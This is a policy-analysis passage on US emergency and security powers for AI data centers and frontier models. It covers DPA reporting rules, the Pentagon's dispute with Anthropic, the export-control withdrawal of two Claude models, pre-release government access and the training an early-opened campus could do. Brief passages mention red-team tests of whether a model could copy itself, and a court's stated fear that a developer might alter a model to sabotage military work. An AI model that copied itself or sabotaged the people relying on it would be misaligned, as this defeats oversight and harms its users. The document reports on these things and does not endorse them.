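PJM and state governors agreed to limit auction prices to protect customers. Power Magazine reported that the July 2026 price would have been about $555 per megawatt per day without the limit, instead of $325. A higher price might attract more plants, but it would have added about $13.3 billion to the auction's cost. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bressler, said the limit reflected doubts that developers could build quickly enough to respond to a higher price.

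Faster permits help most when a developer cannot risk ordering equipment before the permit is issued. Suppose a gas plant needs a two-year environmental study and a turbine that takes four years to arrive. If the developer orders the turbine on the first day, the study finishes long before the turbine arrives, and cutting the study to 28 days saves little or no time. If lenders will not pay for the turbine until the permit is issued, the two waits add up to six years, and the shorter study saves almost two.

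### How soon each emergency power adds electricity

The case for emergency powers also depends on whether they can work before the shortage arrives. Christine Wallace, an executive at the nuclear technology company Everstar, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) that Trump's declaration could bring "gigawatts of new capacity online within years instead of decades". She cited as early results the Energy Department's 11 pilot reactor projects and the faster restart at Three Mile Island, which she credited to an expedited grid connection.

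Neither the pilot reactors nor faster grid connections show what emergency powers can do. The Energy Department approves the reactors under the Atomic Energy Act, and grid operators can speed up connections under their ordinary rules. PJM, for instance, moved 41 projects totaling 7.9 gigawatts to the front of its queue by favoring upgrades at existing sites.

| Power | What it adds | How soon | Main limit |
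|---|---|---|---|
| 202(c) order to keep an old plant open | No new capacity, but prevents a loss | At once | Few plants are about to close at any time |
| 202(c) order to use backup generators | Part of an estimated 35 gigawatts | Within days | Suitable for short shortages; adds pollution |
| DPA priority rating | A turbine or transformer for a favored buyer | When the manufacturer finishes the next suitable unit | Another buyer waits longer |
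| DPA grants, loans and purchases | Plant upgrades, power lines or more factory capacity | Usually years | The recipient still has to build |
| 28-day environmental study | An earlier start to construction | Saves up to about two years | Does not shorten state permits or waits for equipment |

The fastest of these powers keep existing equipment available, while those that could add supply depend on construction. An order to keep a coal plant open could help the grid get through next winter, and a loan to a transformer factory could help in 2030. Neither would do much for a developer that needs several new gigawatts in one place by 2028. PJM's analysts said that "no short-term administrative fixes" could immediately overcome their region's shortage, because it stems from construction times and supply chains.

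A quicker solution, which requires no emergency declaration, may be to connect data centers on condition that they use less power when the grid is under stress. PJM is planning such terms for large customers that do not bring their own new power plants. GridLab cites a Duke University study that found the grid could take on about 100 gigawatts of flexible demand with little effect, twice what the Energy Department expected data centers to add by 2030. PJM is more cautious and wants better evidence of how flexible AI data centers are. Developers might also object to interrupting an expensive training run, though they could use batteries or their own generators for a few hours.

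### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic published *Build AI in America* on July 21, 2025, two days before Trump signed his order on data centers. Most of its proposals relied on ordinary law. Anthropic proposed that the Defense and Energy Departments lease land for data centers, partly to avoid state and local zoning, and that agencies study the general effects of data centers before anyone chose a site. It also suggested that Congress pass a narrow NEPA exemption for data centers on federal land, modeled on the one for chip factories.

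Emergency powers appear in the section on grid connections, as options "if needed as a last resort". Anthropic named two:

- **Title I of the Defense Production Act.** Anthropic argued that a grid connection is a service, so the president could require utilities to provide one promptly for frontier AI training. It said he could be justified in doing so only if the training infrastructure required the connection and no other means of providing it was available.
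- **Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.** Anthropic said the energy secretary "could explore" whether AI's energy needs and importance to national security amounted to an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand. It noted that the secretary would have to renew any such order every 90 days.

The aim was to cut the wait for a connection from 4–6 years to 2–3. Anthropic suggested announcing any requirement well before it took effect to give utilities time to change their procedures. It acknowledged that using such powers could be practically and politically difficult. Its March submission had not requested emergency powers for energy.

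Anthropic's proposals to loosen site oversight went beyond grid connections. It favored national security exemptions in agencies' NEPA rules that would be broader than the existing emergency procedure, and suggested that the Environmental Protection Agency explore similar exemptions from New Source Review air permits. It wanted developers to be free to choose solar, batteries and other sources, and wanted them to pay for transmission so that ordinary customers would not. It did not ask the government to keep old coal plants open or to relax oversight of AI models.

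The Defense Production Act proposal has the stronger legal basis, because the Act covers services and its definition of national defense includes energy production. The 202(c) proposal looks much weaker since the D.C. Circuit's Campbell ruling. It also has a practical problem, because connecting a new data center during a power shortage would make the shortage worse. An order to connect a new power plant would be easier to defend.

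The administration has taken a more ordinary route for connecting large customers to the grid, with Wright asking FERC to write a rule. Congress could also provide clearer authority. A House bill, H.R. 5927, would amend the Defense Production Act to speed up power plants, transmission lines and fuel supplies for designated AI projects, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Would losing the lead make AI less safe?

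Wallace warned that the United States was losing ground to China. The Energy Department's reliability report describes an "AI arms race" without naming a rival, and the department warns in it that failing to power enough data centers could let adversaries shape "digital norms" and control digital infrastructure. This argument is mainly about national power, and a country can lead in AI while developing it carelessly.

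Anthropic made a more specific argument about safety in March 2025, warning that a power shortage could push American developers to train models or store their weights in authoritarian countries that offer cheap energy. Those governments might steal the weights, or disrupt the data centers to pressure the developers. Stolen models could lead to systems without proper security. This concern is about where the weights are, so it applies even if American companies stay ahead. But the government could also address it directly by restricting where companies may send chips and weights.

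The usual reply is that haste on both sides raises the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In the model, the danger can grow when more teams compete or when they are more hostile to one another. If a government treats AI as an emergency because of a rival, and the rival does the same, each gives the other a reason to take fewer precautions.

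The same model gives some support to the case for a larger American lead. When the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is further ahead takes more precautions because it can slow down without losing. The model is simple and does not show how real companies or governments behave. But by its logic, anyone making the China argument has to show that extra electricity would widen the lead and that developers would use the extra time for safety.

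The second point is doubtful because American companies also compete with one another. If faster construction gives all of them more computing power, the United States may pull ahead of China while the race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stays as close as before. No company could then slow down without falling behind a domestic rival. To turn a national lead into more careful development, the government would need rules that applied to every company.

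Emergency construction is also only one way to preserve a lead. Export controls slow rivals without requiring American developers to hurry, although they may encourage China to build its own chip industry. In March 2025, Anthropic argued that restrictions on chip exports had already constrained America's rivals, and asked for stricter ones. After Trump released his AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic welcomed its plans for faster permitting but said strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development were still crucial.

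## Emergency and security powers used on the models themselves

Since 2023, federal officials have used emergency and security powers both to create oversight of AI models and to override a developer's own restrictions. Most of these powers do not require a declared national emergency. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested that the president could use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to connect AI data centers to the grid faster. In February 2026, defense officials threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models.

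### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden used the DPA to create the first federal duty to report on frontier models. Under section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that the three state laws later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to report:

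- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the results had to include any tests of whether a model could help someone obtain biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

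Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. Applicants for ordinary building permits don't have to provide this information, so the order gave federal officials a way to connect a particular data center with the models a company might train there.

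Biden did not need a declared emergency to require any of these reports, because he relied on section 705, the DPA's power to collect information. He did use one for another part of the order, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) that would make cloud companies report foreigners who rented American computing power to train large models. He told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that this part addressed the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

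The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, and proposed a permanent rule that September. Every quarter, developers would have to report any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report, spending a combined 5,000 hours a year. It planned to keep the answers confidential, as the DPA normally requires, so the public would not have seen the test results. Neither the order nor the proposed rule would have let officials stop a release if the results were bad.

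Critics objected that Biden was using a law about industrial production to regulate safety. The Mercatus Center, which favors free markets, pointed out in a paper that he had based the model testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War defense law, although his order also responded to worries about discrimination and lost jobs. The department replied that section 705 of that law covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. It said officials needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough to use because military suppliers were adopting AI.

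That is a good reason to ask about models the military might buy. It is less convincing for models nobody plans to sell to the military, although the department also argued that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The objection about discrimination and jobs is weak against section 4.2 itself, because the reports were about security and dangerous capabilities.

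The courts never settled the question. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. He declared the energy emergency the same day.

### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Its contract ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicted with Anthropic's terms.

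On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that defense officials warned they could cancel the contract, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the DPA to get more authority over its products. *Pentagon gives ultimatum to Anthropic over AI curbs* (Vaid, 2026) described the last option as compulsion under emergency federal powers, but Title I of the DPA does not require a declared emergency. Amodei refused, and Hegseth used procurement law instead. Officials do not appear to have issued an order under the DPA.

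In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that whether an order would have been legal depends on what it demanded. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his analysis does not always favor the company. He distinguishes three possible demands.

The government could use an ordinary priority rating to have its requests to Claude handled before other customers' requests, but the dispute was not about faster service.

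If the government demanded Claude without the contract limits, it could argue that it was ordering the same model on different terms, and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

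Making Anthropic train the restrictions out of Claude looks much more like demanding a new product, which the DPA does not clearly authorize. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because Congress had chosen not to give the courts that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does let it compel companies. But forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression, which the courts have not decided.

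Ignoring a DPA order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein thinks a company would probably obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to block the order. He also points out that a threat can work even if its legality is doubtful. By the time of the meeting, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### The supply-chain designation

After the deadline passed on February 27, Hegseth publicly directed his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department used section 3252 of title 10, which covers military purchasing, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let officials exclude suppliers that might endanger national security, even when no emergency has been declared. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems,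 and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could even use it as a tool to write military software.

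Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that the 2018 law requires a company to take its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed its section 3252 case in a federal trial court in California. The judge there temporarily blocked the designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (Anthropic, 2026). She set it aside in August, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

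The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other designation and refused to pause it on April 8, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 they ruled for the government, 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic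 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two weeks before the Anthropic ruling, other judges on the D.C. Circuit had rejected the Energy Department's first Campbell order because the department had shown only a possible shortage. In the Anthropic case, the court accepted a reasonable fear about the company's future behavior as sufficient. The Energy Department was ordering a private company to run a power plant, while the Defense Department was choosing its own suppliers, and judges usually give the government more freedom when it is a customer.

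The government's best argument also concerns its role as a customer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A general who depends on a model needs to know that its developer will not disable it during an operation.

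This argument would justify ending the contract, but it is a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using the company, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The department could have had a practical reason to keep Claude temporarily, since replacing a model that troops already use takes time.

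The designation did not change Anthropic's duties under state law, but it made voluntary safety restrictions more expensive to keep, and other developers can see what Anthropic lost. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

According to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026), Trump signed a memorandum on military AI on June 5 that requires companies to get approval before altering models the military uses. This would reassure commanders worried about sudden changes, but it could also delay a developer in fixing a dangerous flaw. California's SB 53 might not help, because it has an exception for conflicting federal contracts.

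### Voluntary access before release

The White House was working on a way to examine models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that an early draft of the order asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled that draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, because he reportedly feared it would slow American companies competing with China.

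He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a two-step process. Officials first measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. These partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find their own weaknesses first.

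Trump described the process as voluntary and wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He did not cite a specific statute or a declared emergency. He also wrote that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

The review is narrower than Biden's reporting duty because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward security. It also warns that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract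 hackers.

Unlike Biden's order, Trump's process gives officials a chance to test a model themselves before its release. The Commerce Department had earlier obtained similar access by agreement from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from every frontier developer.

### Two models withdrawn

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used a mandatory power, export controls, to halt foreign use of two Anthropic models. They were Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the more restricted version of the same model. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them 19 days later, on July 1.

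Export controls are restrictions on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Today they rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not require a declared emergency. From 2001 until 2018, presidents kept most controls on civilian technology in force through a national emergency under IEEPA, because Congress had let the previous export law expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, also wrote the proposed reporting rule in 2024.

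A ban on foreign use of a model can also cut off Americans. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A company with millions of online users cannot easily check each one's nationality, so it may have to shut down the service for everyone. But a developer that did check could, in principle, keep offering the model to Americans, so export controls are a poor tool against a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

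Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from ordinary judicial review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but it would be unlikely to get a final ruling within 19 days. Users who lose access would find the decision even harder to challenge.

The withdrawal was the most forceful federal action yet against a released AI model. State frontier laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, while the Commerce Department got two models taken offline at once. Even people who wanted stronger federal oversight disliked the method. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic", and in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treated it as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation.

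On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government had issued no public order requiring this.

### Could the Defense Production Act restrain a model?

In September, Trump said the government already had the power to rein in AI threats under the DPA and existing national security laws. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts cautioned these laws had never been tested against frontier models.

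The power to require information under section 705 is the easiest to defend, because the Commerce Department used it in 2024. Trump could require the same reports again with a new order, but section 705 alone would not let him stop a training run or a release.

To do that, he would probably have to use the allocation power in Title I. For example, he might order a cloud company to use its chips for other work, which would deprive a risky training run of computing power. In October 1942, the War Production Board used a similar power to order nonessential gold mines to close, so that miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals the war needed more. The wartime law it relied on had allocation language very close to the DPA's, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

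But the board closed the mines to free scarce labor and machinery, not because gold was dangerous. Advanced chips might meet the DPA's test for a scarce and essential material. It would be much harder to argue that a finished model does, since a company can copy it at almost no cost. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical when presidents claim sweeping economic powers from general language, as when it struck down Trump's tariffs in February. Rozenshtein adds that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

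Each side's legal position in the Pentagon dispute could later work against it. If the Defense Production Act lets the president make Anthropic retrain Claude without its restrictions, a later president could probably use it to make a developer add restrictions or retrain a model that failed a safety test. If the Act doesn't cover a model's training, no president can use it for either purpose. Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement "overreach", but Hegseth's threat and Trump's statement both imply a much broader reading of the Act than that requirement did.

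All these uses also depend on Congress extending the Act, since a lapse would end the information power as well as Title I.

Instead of issuing a new order, Trump then chose a voluntary agreement, the White House accord that six companies signed on September 29. The accord covers how companies manage risk in general, while the June order covers access to particular models. Because the accord is voluntary, it needs no statute or emergency, and a company has nothing to appeal. If a signatory broke a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission might use ordinary consumer protection law to accuse it of deceiving consumers. A company that left the accord would be harder to penalize.

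### Why critics call it licensing

Trump's June order expressly does not create a license, meaning permission that a company must have before it acts. But Conner (2026) calls the administration's system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The two opinions are not independent, because Conner has led technology policy at the center, a liberal policy institute.

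The critics' case depends on events surrounding the order. A developer deciding whether to share its next model with the government knows that the Commerce Department has already used export controls to shut down two models and that OpenAI limited a release under pressure. The developer may reasonably conclude that it needs the government's approval, even though no rule requires approval.

The government can reply that developers remain legally free to refuse access and that the export action was a separate response to unusual hacking abilities. The critics' case would be weaker if a developer refused access, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. Until that happens, companies have to guess whether they would be punished for refusing.

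J. Benton Heath argues in Just Security that Trump could not have created a mandatory system without a new or existing statute to support it, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. This may be one reason to keep the system informal. A company can sue over a denied permit, but it has little to challenge in court if an official only asks it to wait.

| Federal action | Legal basis | Declared emergency | What is public | Who can challenge it |
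|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models, 2023–2025 | DPA, section 705 | Not needed | The order and proposed rule, but not the companies' answers | A company told to report |
| Threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | DPA, Title I | Not needed | Press accounts | Nobody, unless an order follows |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Section 3252 and the 2018 supply-chain law | Not needed | Court rulings and many filings | The company, in two different courts |
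| Access before release, June 2026 | No specific statute | None cited | The order, but not the benchmark or framework | Difficult for anyone |
| Withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | Export controls | Not needed | The models and dates | The company, on narrow grounds |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | None | The main commitments | Nothing to appeal |

The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether developers may also share their models with foreign governments. Under a formal licensing system, companies would at least know the rules. A drug company applying to the Food and Drug Administration, for example, knows what evidence to submit and can contest a refusal.

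Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Publishing the number of models reviewed, the deadlines and the grounds for objecting would carry much less risk. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, whether a published amount of computing or a classified test, should be only a first screen. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers can stay under a limit or make a model more capable after its main training. The article recommends adding tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on later changes to the model and incident reports.

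Without public criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat developers equally. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The California ruling partly supports this suspicion, since the judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. But the Pentagon and the Commerce Department made separate decisions, and Anthropic's models did have advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also had to limit a release, which suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic.

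## Whether emergency building weakens oversight of frontier models

The federal actions on AI models in 2026 relied on procurement law, export controls and informal pressure, not on the emergency powers that officials were using to keep power plants open and shorten environmental studies. Anyone who argues that emergency building weakens model oversight therefore has to explain how using emergency powers on infrastructure affects the rules for models. At least five explanations are possible, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

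| Route | Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Developers can train large models before safety rules take effect | Published dates and computing estimates, but an assumed saving of time |
| Leverage | Officials give land, money and speed without asking for safety terms | Direct, from the texts of two presidents' orders |
| Information | Shorter reviews remove records of who is building what | Direct evidence that the records are useful, but little that they have disappeared |
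| Precedent | Powers accepted for power plants spread to models | Mostly analogy with past emergencies |
| Dependence | A government that has invested in the buildout is slower to restrain it | Mostly conjecture |

### What one campus could train before the audits begin

Emergency building may weaken oversight because a company can use a data center as soon as it opens, while legislators often set new rules to start years later. Illinois's yearly outside audit is the safeguard most exposed to this delay because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

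Suppose a one-gigawatt data center would normally open on July 1, 2028, but emergency powers let it open 18 months early, on January 1, 2027. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a figure for estimating the extra training: 10 gigawatts of computing equipment can perform up to 2 × 10^22 operations a second. One gigawatt can therefore perform up to about 2 × 10^21.

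OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, provides a check on that number. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment there can draw 824 megawatts, or roughly a gigawatt with cooling, and that its chips match about 1.02 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts each H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, so the total is again about 2 × 10^21 operations a second.

Real training runs reach only part of this speed. At 30 percent, the share Epoch AI assumes, the data center performs about 5 × 10^25 operations a day. In 100 days it completes a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, about ten times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4, the largest to date when Epoch AI made the comparison. Over the 18 months it could perform 2.8 × 10^28 operations, enough for five such runs with some time between them.

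The first run would finish in April 2027, almost nine months before the audit duty begins, and the developer could complete three runs by the end of 2027. On the normal schedule, nobody could train a model there until six months after the duty began.

This is close to the maximum, because the developer would probably use some of the chips for experiments or answering users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also warns that about a fifth of its power estimates may be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. But even a tenth of the computing would exceed the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations many times over.

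No state requires approval before training, so an audit would not have stopped any of these runs. Even without an auditor, the developer would have to publish risk summaries and report serious incidents in 2027. But because of the early opening, the public would have to take more of those reports on trust for a year. An auditor starting in 2028 could still find problems with the 2027 models, though people might have been using them for months by then.

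The 18-month saving is the weakest part of the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began, including projected dates. Saving 18 months would be exceptional, and would probably happen only if a project's lenders were waiting for a long environmental study.

Finishing one campus early also makes less difference when developers already have others. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Emergency powers would matter more if they sped up the whole industry. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months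 since August 2024. At that rate, putting the industry 18 months ahead would make the largest site on any given date about six times as powerful as it would otherwise be.

Developers may also have ways around a local power shortage. Epoch AI worked out how a company could split one training run among 23 data centers near existing gas plants, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs and at most five days to a 100-day run. Companies would still prefer one big campus because it is simpler to run, but Epoch AI concluded that power is unlikely to slow AI's growth much. If so, emergency powers bring forward less training than critics fear, which also weakens supporters' case that the powers are needed.

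### Whether slower construction would make AI safer

Some people want to use construction permits to slow AI down. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop new AI data centers until national safeguards exist, including some to ensure AI is "safe and effective", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would make permission to build depend on AI safety, which no ordinary permit does. It is unlikely to pass either house, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

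The basic case for slowing AI development is that safety research takes time. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it could be catastrophic if each generation of AI arrives before researchers know how to make it safe, and that even limited or temporary restraint could help a good deal. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The essay also lists ways restraint could backfire, such as giving authoritarian governments an advantage, concentrating power in whoever enforces the limits, or provoking a political backlash.

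Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, doubts that stopping construction is a good way to get that time. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser calls it a "double-bank shot" because the government would regulate buildings to limit computing, and thereby limit what AI can do. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, companies kept building elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A country that drives data centers abroad also loses some of its influence over them. Purser would rather have Congress fund a stronger AI safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models.

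To address this, the Sanders bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. That might work for a while, since the most advanced chips come from few suppliers, but Purser expects lasting controls to push other countries to develop their own chips.

Some people who worry about AI risk also object that progress in software would continue during a pause. In *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor warned of an "overhang", in which developers suddenly get much more computing power after a pause and quickly build systems that nobody knows how to handle. The contributor thought a pause would help only if people used it for safety work.

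Slow permits are an even cruder tool than a moratorium because the delay depends on a data center campus's wetlands, turbines and neighbors, not on how dangerous its models are. A careful developer may wait longer than a careless one. The timing argument is therefore a reason to be wary of speeding up construction while model oversight is still weak, but it does not show that an extra year of environmental review makes AI safer.

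### Help without safety terms

Officials who review a site have never tested the model that a company will train there. Skipping a site review therefore doesn't remove a safety check on AI, as the simplest form of the claim holds. Neither a 28-day environmental study nor a four-year one would examine the model, though the shorter study leaves out a lot that matters to neighbors.

The leverage argument avoids this problem because it concerns favors rather than permits. A developer that meets the legal standard for an air permit can expect to receive one, but no company has a right to federal land, a federal loan or priority in buying electrical transformers, so officials can ask for something in return when they grant these.

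President Biden's order on federal sites told officials to include terms on model security and evaluation in leases, but President Trump's replacement order dropped that instruction. Congress could still attach conditions to the financial support that Trump's order plans for data centers, as the AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* argues.

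It is uncertain how much safety the government gave up, since Biden's terms never required a model to pass a test. A company that disliked the terms could also have built on private land, as most companies do, so asking for too much might have left officials with empty sites and no influence.

The size of the federal projects makes that last objection less convincing. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks around the world have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. The campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, alone could reach 10 gigawatts, about half that total. A developer would struggle to find another site that large, so it might well accept a security standard or an evaluation to get it.

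The government has the most leverage before it signs a lease. The Portsmouth lease runs for 20 years, and once the tenant has built its data centers, officials who want new terms will have to offer something in return or find a law that lets them impose the terms. The same would be true of a lease signed after a full environmental study, so most of the lost leverage comes from what the government chose to ask for, not from its use of emergency powers.

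### What permit files reveal

Public permit files are one of the main ways outsiders learn how much computing AI companies are building. Epoch AI uses them together with satellite images and company statements. An air permit for backup generators often lists their number and size, which helps outsiders estimate how much power the data center will use. Applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the owner's name.

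Permit applications and construction progress help people oversee models because they show which companies could soon train much larger ones. Epoch AI used both to forecast when Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would open. A legislator could use such forecasts to decide how soon a rule needs to take effect.

Satellites can replace some of this information. Large data centers need so much cooling equipment that it is hard to hide, and Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from the number and size of the fans. But permits help check these estimates. For a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from an aerial image, and a permit listed almost exactly the same figure. At the Wisconsin campus, researchers first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an impossibly high 1.5 gigawatts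 for a single building. Satellites also show little about a campus before construction starts, when the public can still influence it.

County hearings and permits don't reliably show who will use the chips. Epoch AI says that deals between AI developers and the companies that own data centers are often secret, so a hearing may identify a construction company but not the AI developer. A permit never describes the model. Biden's reporting requirement would have linked data centers to models, but only for federal officials.

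Emergency powers have probably removed little of this information so far. The Interior Department's fast reviews cut public comments and drafts, but they cover energy projects, not the data centers themselves. Developers still need state air permits, and those files contain most of the useful details. Residents have lost more information to nondisclosure agreements like Amazon's in Oregon, which companies can use without an emergency. The information argument would be much stronger if states or the Environmental Protection Agency cut public notice for data centers, or if Congress exempted data centers from air permits.

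### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

The precedent argument is that once people accept emergency powers over power plants, presidents will find it easier to use similar powers on AI models. It draws on an older debate about whether governments give back the powers they gain in a crisis.

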